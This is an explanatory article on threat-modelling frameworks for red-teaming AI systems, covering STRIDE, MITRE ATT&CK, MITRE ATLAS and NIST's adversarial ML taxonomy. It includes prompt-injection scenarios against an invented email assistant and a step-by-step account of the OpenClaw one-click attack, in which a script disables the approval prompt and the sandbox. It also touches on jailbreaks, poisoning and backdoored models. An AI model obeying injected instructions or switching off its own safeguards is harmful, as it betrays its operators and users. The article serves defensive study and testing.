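# Threat-modelling frameworks for red-teaming AI systems, and the threat intelligence behind them

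## What threat models, threat intelligence and red-teaming are

Red-teaming is testing a system by acting as its attacker, with the owner's permission. Companies that build or deploy AI systems use it to find out how their products fail under attack before a hostile attacker does. No team has time to try every attack, so AI teams choose among them with the help of two aids borrowed from ordinary computer security. A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, how, and what its owners will do about it. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their targets that analysts have collected and interpreted to guide defence.

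Public bodies, companies and volunteer groups now publish frameworks that bring the two together for AI. A framework here is a published scheme that sorts threats into named categories, so that a team can look up what others have observed or demonstrated and plan its own tests. Some framework makers start from research papers, some collect incidents, and some poll practitioners. A prominent entry is often not a sign that the threat is common, though readers easily take it as one.

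### The four questions of threat modelling

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions a team asks itself: what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it has done a good enough job. One of the fifteen, the consultant Adam Shostack, refined the wording between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains why he wants people to keep that wording unchanged.

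The team usually answers the first question with a drawing, often a data flow diagram that shows where data enters, where it is stored and which component handles it. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" in this question because "building" covers the whole system, including finished parts that are no longer practical to change. The second question, "What can go wrong?", is deliberately free of jargon so that an executive and an engineer can both answer it. In answer to the third, a team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to somebody else. A decision to do nothing, with the reason written down, also counts as a result.

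People dispute the wording of the last question. Shostack asks whether the team did "a good job"; the Manifesto added "enough" to help organisations that are just starting. He accepts that this helps them but thinks it draws attention away from the long view, such as whether penetration tests, bug bounties and incident reports turn up fewer problems than they did a year ago. Red teams can therefore use the list of things that can go wrong to decide what to try, and the modellers can use the results to judge how good their list was.

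### STRIDE on a small AI system

Microsoft used to ask its engineers to brainstorm answers to the second question and found that they did better with the structure of STRIDE, an acronym that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised in 1999 for six kinds of threat. In an invented example, a shop runs a language-model assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up orders, drafts replies from a set of help pages and can issue small refunds. The meanings in the table follow Microsoft's *The STRIDE Threat Model* (2005).

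| Category | Meaning | In the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using somebody else's identity | An outsider forges a customer's address and asks where her parcel is |
| Tampering | Changing data maliciously | Somebody edits a help page, and the assistant starts quoting a false returns policy |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and the shop has no log of the request |
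| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | The model copies one customer's address into a reply to another |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable to valid users | A flood of very long emails uses up the shop's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers the user should not have | An email contains an instruction to approve a refund, and the model approves it |

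For the last row, the shop could require a human to approve refunds (mitigation), take the refund tool away from the model (elimination) or cap refunds at a sum it can afford to lose (mostly acceptance). A red team would then write emails of that kind and see how the system responds. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* follows the same order for a small system named Husky AI, starting with the diagram and the threats and covering the attacks in later posts.

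STRIDE's six categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the scheme isn't a rigorous classification, since an attacker who gains extra privileges can use them to tamper with data. The overlap matters little when teams are looking for threats, but it can distort their counts, because two teams may put the same attack in different categories.

AI strains STRIDE in another way. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that traditional software treats untrusted input as data, while a generative model receives conversation and instructions in a single stream. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which a user types database commands into a form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep commands and data apart.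 The article argues that a similar fix is unlikely for language models, because people want them to follow instructions in plain text. STRIDE also has no category for harm without an attacker. If the assistant invents a returns policy and a customer relies on it, the error fits none of STRIDE's categories, yet Microsoft wants threat modellers to treat such errors as first-class concerns.

### Threat intelligence, indicators and behaviour

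NIST, the US standards institute, defined threat intelligence in its 2016 guide to information sharing as threat information that has been "aggregated, transformed, analyzed, interpreted, or enriched" to give decision-makers context. IEEE's *Cyber threat intelligence* makes the same distinction. For example, it counts a list of malicious internet addresses as data, and an assessment of who is likely to attack a given organisation, and by which techniques, as intelligence.

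Most threat intelligence reports consist mainly of indicators of compromise and descriptions of tactics, techniques and procedures. Indicators of compromise are traces of an attack that a tool can search for, such as an address, a domain name or the hash of a malicious file (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). Tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attacker's behaviour. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, a technique is the general method, and a procedure is the exact series of steps in one case.

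Indicators are precise and short-lived. David Bianco's blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), which many defenders still cite, ranks what defenders can detect by how hard it is for an attacker to replace. Hashes are at the bottom, because changing one bit of a file produces a new hash. The ranking then moves up through IP addresses, which a capable attacker can change at will; domain names, which someone must register and pay for; the distinctive traces that tools leave on networks and machines; and the tools themselves. Behaviour is at the top, because an attacker whose methods no longer work has to learn new ones or give up.

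The ranking also applies to AI, where the gaps between its levels may be wider. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reprints hashes of malicious model files that investigators found on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Those hashes will catch exact copies but miss a file that its author has saved again with a trivial change, so the paper also reviews "fuzzy" hashes, which tolerate small differences. A malicious email to the shop's assistant is even easier to vary, because its author can reword it in seconds. A description of the attack method is therefore more useful to a red team than a list of known malicious strings.

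### How MITRE ATT&CK sorts attacks

The best-known catalogue of attacker behaviour is ATT&CK, from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces it to exercises that MITRE began in 2010 on a live, closely watched part of its own network. One team imitated known attackers, another tried to detect them, and both needed the same names for what the attackers did. MITRE built the first version in September 2013 and published it in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics, all aimed at Windows. Later versions added macOS, Linux, mobile devices, cloud services and industrial control systems.

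For example, the tactic Discovery, in which an intruder tries to learn about the machine they have reached, includes a technique named System Network Configuration Discovery. One procedure for this technique is to run ipconfig.exe, an ordinary Windows program that prints network settings. Another is to call a PowerShell command that returns the same details. MITRE also links techniques to the hacking groups and software that have used them, so a reader can start from a group and look up the techniques it has used.

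Defenders had good reason to adopt this, because they could describe a group's conduct without depending on the tools it used that month, see which techniques many groups share, and list the ones their own monitoring would miss. Buyers could compare security products against the same list. MITRE, which publishes it, says it is used in fields including intrusion detection, threat hunting, red-teaming and risk management, and few people in security would dispute that.

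Strom and colleagues distinguish two ways to test with the catalogue. In adversary emulation, testers imitate particular attackers using intelligence reports about them. In red-teaming, testers attack with an adversary's mindset but without using known intelligence. People who test AI systems mostly use "red-teaming" for both, and treat emulation as the special case in which testers follow the recorded behaviour of real attackers step by step.

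The same paper warns against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. MITRE includes ipconfig.exe because attackers have run it, but administrators run it routinely, so alerting on every use would produce too many alerts for analysts to handle. Covering every technique is also unrealistic. ATT&CK's categories change too. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, so anyone counting attacks by tactic before and after that date has to recode the older ones.

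### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

ATT&CK was originally based on attacks on ordinary computers. AI systems run on ordinary computers, so they are exposed to all of these attacks, as well as some specific to AI. Microsoft's *AI/ML systems adversarial threat modeling* lists most of the AI-specific classes below, but prompt injection came later.

- In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a finished model gives a wrong answer, for instance by changing an image slightly so that a classifier misreads it.
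- In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns, to cause chosen errors or to spoil the model altogether.
- In model extraction, the attacker sends a model enough queries to build a working copy of it.
- In inference of private data, the attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct training records (inversion) or to learn whether one person's record was among them (membership inference).
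- In prompt injection, the attacker places text in a language model's input, either in the chat or in a document the model will read, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions.
- In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a model, dataset or software library on which somebody else will build.

Most of these have rough equivalents in older security work. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) compares targeted evasion to a remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker now controls the model's decision, and inversion to a covert disclosure of information. It also calls poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because no standard defences existed and developers trained on unvetted public data. Both reasons concern exposure to attack rather than how many attacks had occurred.

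In all six classes the AI system is the target. Attackers also use AI as a tool against people and ordinary computers. Krawczyk and colleagues mention automated malware, tailored phishing messages and deepfaked audio and video. A bank that fears cloned voices on its phone line won't solve that problem by red-teaming its chatbot. Yet counts of "AI threats" often combine the two kinds of attack. The October 2026 edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in one phrase, along with a campaign entry for a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which the attackers used AI as a tool. Incident collections are broader still. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, covers any alleged harm or near-harm that involves an AI system, so it includes a case where a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, even though there was no attack.

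Some events belong on both sides. If an intruder uses prompt injection to hijack a programmer's coding assistant and then has it search the machine for passwords, the assistant is first the target of an attack and then a tool for one. A careful analyst would tag the event under both and note the double tagging.

### From report to test

Suppose someone hides an instruction in an email, and another shop's assistant obeys it and sends out a stranger's order history. Investigators write a report, and the maintainers of a catalogue file the case under prompt injection. Our shop's team finds the entry and adds a line to its threat model, and a tester writes a set of hostile emails based on that line, but information can be lost at every step.

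Krawczyk and colleagues note that many attacks on AI go unreported or come to light only after deployment. Readers also neglect part of what is published. When the security firm Mandiant exposed the hacking group known as Comment Crew in February 2013, defenders focused on the long list of domain names in one appendix. Bianco complained that hardly anyone discussed another appendix, which described the behaviour of more than 40 of the group's tools. Indicators also tend to circulate without context. A paper from the security vendor DomainTools describes analysts working with hashes and addresses without the cluster of observations that gave them meaning.

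Cataloguing an attack deliberately leaves out detail. A technique is an abstraction over many procedures, so the catalogue may omit the wording of the email, the model behind the assistant and the number of failed attempts. Sometimes details are also missing because nobody recorded them. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the core fields in the AI Incident Database (title, date, who deployed the system, who was harmed) were almost always complete, but the optional classifications were filled in inconsistently. Attacker intent is optional, so it is hard to separate attacks from accidents.

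When a team builds its own threat model from the catalogue, it keeps what seems to fit its part of the system. Shostack defends this narrow focus, arguing that each team can best deal with threats to the parts it is working on, and that ever wider views produce findings few people can act on. Microsoft's guidance for AI favours a wider view, on the ground that AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries. In the hostile email example, the people who run the inbox see harmless text, the people who run refunds see a valid request from the assistant, and neither group has the attack in its own diagram. Microsoft's approach seems better for assistants that can use tools.

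Finally, the tester turns one line of the threat model into a few procedures. If five phrasings fail, another might still work, and the same five might work on another day. The same input can also produce different outputs from one run to the next. If an email succeeds once in 50 attempts on average, a tester who sends it ten times will see no success about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power) and may remove the threat from the list. Planning a red-team exercise includes deciding how to choose and repeat such tests.

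### Three kinds of prevalence

A team that wants to put common threats first needs to know what "common" refers to. Three different fractions go by that name.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Literature prevalence | Papers in a defined sample that deal with the threat | All papers in the sample |
| Recorded prevalence | Entries in an incident collection that involve the threat | All entries in the collection |
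| Field prevalence | Exposed systems (or interactions) in which the threat occurs in a stated period | All exposed systems (or interactions) in that period |

Stickers that make a car's vision system misread road signs can illustrate three kinds of prevalence, here with invented numbers. In a sample of 1,000 papers on attacks against machine learning, 100 might study such physical attacks, a literature prevalence of 10%. These attacks suit researchers, who can run the experiment with a printer and a camera. A collection of 1,000 AI incidents might include one such attack, a recorded prevalence of 0.1%. Neither figure gives the field prevalence. Measuring that would require watching a known number of cars for a known time and recognising each case where a sticker caused a car to go through a stop sign.

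The recorded prevalence of an attack type depends heavily on the denominator. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a count of 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident. A share of reports therefore gives extra weight to incidents that the press covered heavily. The database also includes accidents and scams, so a wave of deepfake fraud would lower the recorded share of poisoning even if the number of poisoning attacks stayed the same.

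The prevalence of an attack in the field can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per system or per interaction. Suppose one email in a million carries a prompt injection, a prevalence of 0.0001% per interaction. If 1,000 companies each run an assistant that reads ten million emails a year, and the attacks are spread evenly, each assistant meets about ten of them, so the yearly prevalence per system is close to 100%. Based on this kind of arithmetic, Microsoft recommends prioritising threats by severity and choosing the response by frequency, with human review for rare disasters and automated controls for everyday threats.

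## MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks built from case studies

MITRE, the publisher of ATT&CK, also keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). Like ATT&CK, it groups techniques under tactics and links them to recorded examples. The examples are its weak point, because there are only a few dozen case studies and they mix real attacks on real victims with researchers' tests of whether an attack would work.

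### From threat matrix to monthly releases

MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations published the forerunner of ATLAS, the Adversarial Machine Learning (ML) Threat Matrix, in 2020. The ATLAS website followed in June 2021 with 13 case studies and 16 tactics, and 14 of the tactics came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The October release added two case studies, one about backdoors in the deep-learning models inside mobile apps and one about confusing the neural networks that some antivirus products use (MITRE, 2021).

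ATLAS had 33 case studies by September 2025, when MITRE issued version 5.0.0 of the data. The table's August 2026 figures come from *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), an article by the training company EC-Council, and the article cites the ATLAS site.

| Date | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 47 | – | 13 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 47 | – | 15 |
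| September 2025 | 15 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 170 | 35 | 57 |

A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. EC-Council cites "170 techniques", but CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary page from another training company, gives about 101 techniques for the May 2026 release and reaches 170 only by including sub-techniques.

The catalogue gained 18 case studies in the 47 months between October 2021 and September 2025, then 24 in the next eleven months, nearly six times the earlier monthly rate. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes changes at MITRE in roughly the same period: new forms for proposing cases and techniques, a group of companies helping to find them, and a move to monthly releases. More people were looking for cases and MITRE could publish them sooner, so the faster growth doesn't show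 that attacks on AI became six times as frequent.

People often copy ATLAS totals and attach them to the wrong release. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0 (November 2025). LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the same figures for version 5.4.0, which Vectra AI dates to February 2026. Vectra AI is probably right. MITRE numbers its case studies from zero and had reached AML.CS0051 by 9 February 2026, so there were 52 by then unless it had withdrawn some.

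### What the catalogue holds

Each ATLAS entry is a tactic, technique, mitigation or case study. Tactics and techniques work as they do in ATT&CK, but two of the tactics are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from querying a public service to having a copy of its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack, such as by training a substitute for the target model and testing attacks on it offline.

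CyberDefenders explains that an attacker's level of access largely determines which techniques they can use. In the earlier example of the shop whose assistant reads customers' emails, an outsider can reach the assistant only by email, so the shop's red team could drop any technique that needs the model's weights. If the shop built the assistant on a model that anyone can download, the team would need to include those techniques.

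A mitigation, as Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, define it, is a security concept or class of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding. One example is the AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and other components inside a product. MITRE links each mitigation to the techniques it should hinder. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) treats these links as a set of pairs,

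R ⊆ T × M,

where T is the set of techniques, M the set of mitigations, and a pair (t, m) is in R if mitigation m is associated with technique t. The aim is to calculate, from evidence about one particular system, how feasible each technique would be against it. ATLAS alone can't supply that answer, because its mitigations don't refer to any particular technology. Somebody has to decide which mitigations are essential for each technique, which are optional, and what an inspector would accept as proof that one is in place. Only then can a program turn the links into four ordered conditions per technique and read off a level of feasibility.

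The same gap affects red teams. If ATLAS lists guardrails as a mitigation for prompt injection, the shop's testers know to attack them, but they still have to find out how well the shop's guardrails work.

MITRE publishes the catalogue as a single text file, ATLAS.yaml, with schemas that formally define what each entry must contain. A few lines of Python can load it, according to MITRE's instructions as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms. The data also comes in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, and in a format for the ATLAS Navigator, a web tool for annotating the matrix. MISP, a platform on which organisations share threat intelligence, includes a copy of the ATLAS techniques so that analysts can tag their reports with them. A red team can use the files to mark which techniques it has tried, or compare two releases to see what MITRE has added since the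 last exercise.

Colter and colleagues explain that MITRE updates ATLAS whenever it releases a new version of ATT&CK. If MITRE has kept to that, the April 2026 split of Defense Evasion makes it harder to compare counts by tactic over time in ATLAS as well as in ATT&CK.

### How an attack becomes a list of steps

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own devices and that can act on their files and accounts. In early 2026 a researcher showed that a single click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the machine running OpenClaw. The flaw has an entry in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities, and MITRE wrote up the attack as case study AML.CS0050. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution*, a third-party version of the record, classes the attack as an exercise and divides it into nine steps. Two of these belong to Resource Development,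 the tactic for an attacker's preparations. The table covers the attack from the click onwards.

| What happened | Tactic |
|---|---|
| The victim clicked a link, and a script on the researcher's page ran in the browser | Execution |
| The script opened OpenClaw's control page in a way that made it send its access token to the researcher's server | Credential Access |
| The script got around the restriction that keeps outside websites from connecting to OpenClaw | Defense Evasion |
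| The script logged in with the stolen token | Privilege Escalation |
| The script switched off the setting that makes OpenClaw ask the user before running dangerous commands | Defense Evasion |
| The script switched off the sandbox, an isolated area, so that commands would run directly on the machine | Privilege Escalation |

MITRE ties each step to a technique as well as a tactic. Three techniques in its wider review of attacks on OpenClaw, MITRE (2026), clearly fit this case. User Execution: Malicious Link matches the click, Modify AI Agent Configuration matches the switched-off confirmation setting, and Escape to Host matches the switched-off sandbox. In February 2026 MITRE had no mitigation for any of them and marked all three "Still Under Investigation".

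Testers can reuse individual steps. The shop's assistant has no sandbox setting, but a human has to approve its refunds, so testers could adapt the fifth row of the table and check whether someone with a stolen staff login can switch that approval off. None of the six steps requires fooling the language model. The script attacks ordinary software around the model, so a red team that only wrote hostile prompts would have missed the attack.

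The case study shows only that the chain of steps worked on the versions with the flaw. Because it records an exercise with no victims, it can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen.

### Who supplies the cases

Anyone can propose a case study through the ATLAS website, which checks the uploaded file against the schema. A MITRE fact sheet (2023) highlights one submission about an attack that defeated a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system and cost over $77 million. Security companies also contribute. For example, MITRE developed the agent techniques in its September 2025 release with Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents.

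Companies are often reluctant to publish their own break-ins. In September 2024 MITRE opened AI Incident Sharing, a confidential channel through which anyone can submit an incident. In return, the submitting organisation can join the community that receives anonymised data about other organisations' incidents (IT Brew, *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative*, 2024). MITRE compares the arrangement to CVE, which it also operates, and to a data-sharing programme for aviation safety. Colter and colleagues say that useful reports cover the AI components involved, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected.

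This is a sensible arrangement, and it probably brings in cases that would otherwise stay secret. But the data goes only to members, and everyone else sees just the case studies that MITRE publishes. Either collection could grow without the other, so outsiders can't use the size of the public catalogue to estimate how many incidents MITRE knows about.

The companies that help MITRE find cases belong to a project called Secure AI, which began in 2024 at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research organisation whose members are mostly large companies. Colter and colleagues name 15 partners for the first round, and Cunningham and Dotter name 16 for the round that ended in April 2026. Ten appear on both lists, among them Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Verizon and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. Five of the 16 partners in the later round are banks. OpenAI,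 Anthropic and Google are on neither list, so the project draws mainly on companies that buy or defend AI systems and much less on developers of the leading models.

What members bring isn't always a report of an attack on themselves. Colter and colleagues describe several contributions from 2024:

- Booz Allen Hamilton gathered material on membership inference, including an experiment in which researchers recovered over 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200 in query fees.
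- Standard Chartered pointed out that attackers can strip the safety training from models whose weights they can download and modify.
- Verizon drew attention to an X user, Pliny the Prompter, who posts ways of getting new models to ignore their restrictions.
- Researchers at HiddenLayer had hidden ransomware inside an image-recognition model.

All of these are useful to a red team, but none is a break-in at a member company. The same release also included a serious incident, ShadowRay. Ray is open-source software for spreading AI work across many machines. It lacked an authorization check, and security scans didn't report this because people still disputed whether it was a flaw or a feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers ran their own jobs on other people's Ray clusters, stole sensitive information and mined cryptocurrency. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing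 time at almost $1 billion.

*Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) set out plans for Secure AI's second round, including faster incident sharing and a larger catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter report over 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations, over 20 case studies, and playbooks for imitating attacks on company chatbots, but they give no figure for incidents shared.

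They also credit the project with helping to produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, but don't name the event it covered. That event was almost certainly the OpenClaw attacks. MITRE published its review of them on 9 February 2026 and described it as the first in a series. In the announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) thanked the head of the Secure AI project for contributing.

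The review covers the one-click attack and three others. On 25 January a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, read the credentials stored behind them and ran commands through the chat window. A day later, a poisoned "skill", an add-on that users download from a shared registry, appeared. Its makers exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make it look trustworthy, and it was downloaded over 4,000 times in an hour. On 3 February HiddenLayer showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent, letting an attacker send it further commands from a remote server. MITRE wrote up all four cases within six days of the last one, which is quick for a catalogue that had averaged fewer than five new cases a year until 2025.

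### What the maturity label records

Many of the case studies are exercises, so users of ATLAS need to know which techniques real attackers have used. To show this, MITRE added a "Technique Maturity" field to the data file in September 2025. MITRE defines the field as the level of evidence behind a technique's use, and it has three values.

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
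- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized means that a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

The values correspond to the three kinds of source listed in MITRE's *ATLAS*, an early description of the project: academic research, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and observations of real attacks. Cunningham and Dotter say the matrix now has a filter for the field, so users can separate emerging threats from mature ones.

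The label depends on the strongest piece of evidence. If each piece of evidence for a technique counts as 1 (feasible), 2 (demonstrated) or 3 (realized), the technique's maturity is

max(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

and adding more evidence of the same strength never changes it. A technique that criminals have used once gets the same "realized" as one they have used five hundred times, and a technique that appears in five hundred laboratory papers is still "feasible". Read literally, the definitions also don't let a label fall. If attackers used a method once in 2019 and every vendor has since closed the hole, the technique still counts as realized.

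A single incident can also raise the labels of many techniques at once. The one-click attack on OpenClaw, for example, uses nine techniques. If a criminal had used it against a real user, that one event would have been enough to label all nine "realized".

The label isn't wholly independent of frequency. Suppose that attackers use a technique n times, and that each use has an independent chance q of reaching MITRE as a confirmed incident. The chance that the technique earns "realized" is then

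1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if one use in a hundred comes to light, a technique with ten uses has about a 10% chance of getting the label, and a technique with 500 uses has over 99%. If only one use in 10,000 comes to light, even 500 uses give a chance of about 5%. Membership inference could well be detected this rarely, because the attacker's queries look ordinary and the victim may never notice the attack. It could be widespread and still have no confirmed incident.

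MITRE goes further in the OpenClaw review, where it proposes to use attack maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood" and to rank vulnerabilities by how often techniques recur across the cases. Sundar similarly writes of "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". But researchers carried out all four attacks, on one product and within ten days. The techniques that recur, such as prompt injection and changing the agent's configuration, are the ones those researchers got to work on OpenClaw. They are good candidates for testing OpenClaw or an agent built like it, but four exercises can't show whether criminals favour the same techniques.

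MITRE did have some outside evidence. It labelled most of the techniques in the review "demonstrated", and used "realized" for supply-chain compromise through AI software and for sending data out through an agent's tools. It also wrote that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere, which seems to conflict with its statement that seven of them were new and unique to OpenClaw.

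The field is still useful to a red team as a sign of how much is known about an attack. "Realized" means there is a record of a real attacker's behaviour, which adversary emulation requires. "Demonstrated" means someone has got the attack to work on a realistic system, so the testers needn't start from nothing. Neither label should decide the order of testing by itself. ShadowRay is a real incident, but the shop can ignore it because it runs no Ray clusters. A way to make an email assistant misuse its tools belongs near the top of the shop's list even if only researchers have done it.

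Each technique's label is a field in ATLAS.yaml, so anyone can work out what share of the techniques carries each label, but that share doesn't show how many attacks took place. Anyone using the case studies to work out how often attacks have been recorded should at least separate the incidents from the exercises first. EC-Council's introduction describes the catalogue as documenting "real-world attacks on AI systems", although its table of ATLAS components counts 57 case studies "drawn from actual incidents and security research".

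### Is ATLAS behind the times?

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (December 2025) sets out a rival framework from the networking company Cisco. The report ranks ATLAS among the most comprehensive catalogues of attacks on AI, but finds gaps in its coverage of content safety, multimodal attacks (which use images or sound as well as text) and the orchestration of agents. It also criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks and lacking forward-looking scenarios. Cisco has an interest in finding gaps that its own framework can fill, so these criticisms need checking against what MITRE has published.

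The criticism was already partly out of date on agents, because three months earlier MITRE had added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, nearly all of them about agents. They cover poisoning an agent's memory or current conversation, changing its configuration, searching that configuration for passwords, finding out which tools it has and what triggers it, and using those tools to collect data or send data out. One addition, LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered, covers injected instructions that take effect only when a later event triggers them. The OpenClaw review led to more additions, including the destruction of data through an agent's tools.

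Cisco's word, however, was "orchestration", which concerns how several agents work together, and most of these additions describe an attack on a single agent. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a comparison of frameworks from March 2026, disagrees with Cisco. It rates ATLAS strong on attacks that exploit the trust between agents and on prompt injection that spreads from one agent to the next, and it cites the ATLAS case study of Morris II, a prompt that copies itself from one AI assistant to another. The case study is fair evidence that ATLAS covers the subject, but weaker evidence that it does so in depth, since researchers built Morris II as a demonstration. The comparison also credits ATLAS with 14 tactics, fewer than in any of the releases in the table above, so it may rely on an old description. Cisco seems to have been wrong about agents in general but may have had a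 point about groups of them.

The complaint about multimodal attacks has held up better. None of the fifteen additions from September 2025 is specifically about images, audio or video. ATLAS has older material on fooling face-recognition systems, such as the tax-authority case, but those systems take only one kind of input. A team testing an assistant that reads screenshots and listens to voice messages would have to adapt the general prompt-injection entry on its own.

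Cisco is also right that ATLAS has little on content safety, meaning harmful output such as abuse or dangerous advice. MITRE designed the catalogue around adversaries, so it has an entry for jailbreaks, in which a user deliberately gets a model to break its rules. But like STRIDE, ATLAS doesn't cover harm without an attacker, such as dangerous medical advice to someone who asked in good faith. This is a reasonable limit for a catalogue of attacks, though a team that uses ATLAS as its only source of test ideas will overlook such failures.

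Cisco adds that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls or governance practices. ATLAS does list mitigations, but the risk-assessment paper found them too general to serve as requirements. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* points to a companion work, SAFE-AI, that connects ATLAS threats to the security controls in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. Organisations that need a list of controls for an audit can start with SAFE-AI.

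The remaining criticism is that ATLAS looks backward, which is true of any catalogue that requires evidence. The delay can be long. The ShadowRay case study appeared in September 2024, after the attackers had already had seven months to operate. For OpenClaw the delay was under a week, and monthly releases should keep it short for other cases. The category of "documented attacks" is also broader than Cisco's wording suggests, because MITRE accepts techniques that have worked only in a laboratory. ATLAS leaves out attacks that nobody has tried yet. If MITRE added speculative attacks, users would find it harder to tell which ones have worked. A team about to launch a new kind of product is better placed to imagine new attacks, because it knows what the product can do and can ask "What can go wrong?" before any attacker has seen it.

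## The NIST taxonomy, a classification drawn from research papers

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* is a classification that draws mostly on research papers, whereas MITRE builds ATLAS from recorded attacks and demonstrations. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data, and of defences against them. NIST describes each attack by the kind of system it works on, the stage at which it happens, and what the attacker wants, controls and knows, rather than breaking it into steps as MITRE does.

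NIST issued a first draft taxonomy in October 2019 (NIST, 2019) and replaced it in March 2023 with a new one, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023). A finished version followed in January 2024. The current edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* is AI 100-2 E2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, by Hamin (2026) and four of her co-authors from the 2025 edition. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". A recent executive order requires the new term in official documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

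*AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), the lead author's slides for a 2025 forum, describes the taxonomy as "maintained annually". However, the two finished editions came out 14 months apart, and the draft followed 20 months after the second. ATLAS has monthly releases, so it will usually include a new attack first.

### Five questions about one attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along five axes, which the table below phrases as questions. The example is again the email assistant that the shop's staff use. An outsider hides an instruction in an email, and the assistant follows it. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker can alter something the assistant will read but isn't its user.

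| Question | NIST's options | The hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of system is it? | Predictive (it classifies or forecasts) or generative (it produces text, images and so on) | Generative, running as an agent |
| When does the attack happen? | Training or deployment | Deployment |
| What does the attacker want? | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise or, for generative systems, misuse | Any of the first three, depending on the instruction |
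| What does the attacker control? | For generative systems: training data, the model, queries to it, or resources it reads | Resources (the email) |
| What does the attacker know? | Everything (white-box), something (grey-box) or almost nothing (black-box) | Black-box, if the outsider knows only that the shop has an assistant |

The attacker's goal depends on what the email asks for. If the assistant pays a refund that the shop doesn't owe, the attack is an integrity violation, because the assistant is working for someone other than the shop. If it replies with another customer's address, the attack is a privacy compromise. If the email sends it into an endless series of order lookups, the attack is an availability breakdown. A fourth goal, misuse, is to get a model to produce something its owner has tried to block, such as instructions for a weapon.

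Classifying what the attacker controls takes more care. NIST calls a prompting attack "direct" when the attacker is the system's primary user. If the shop let the assistant answer customers without staff, the customer writing the email would arguably be the primary user, and the same words would count as a direct attack. Two red teams could therefore classify identical emails differently, so it helps to record who the user was. The shop should also check whether it trains the model further on old emails, because anyone who writes to the shop would then have some control over the training data and could poison it.

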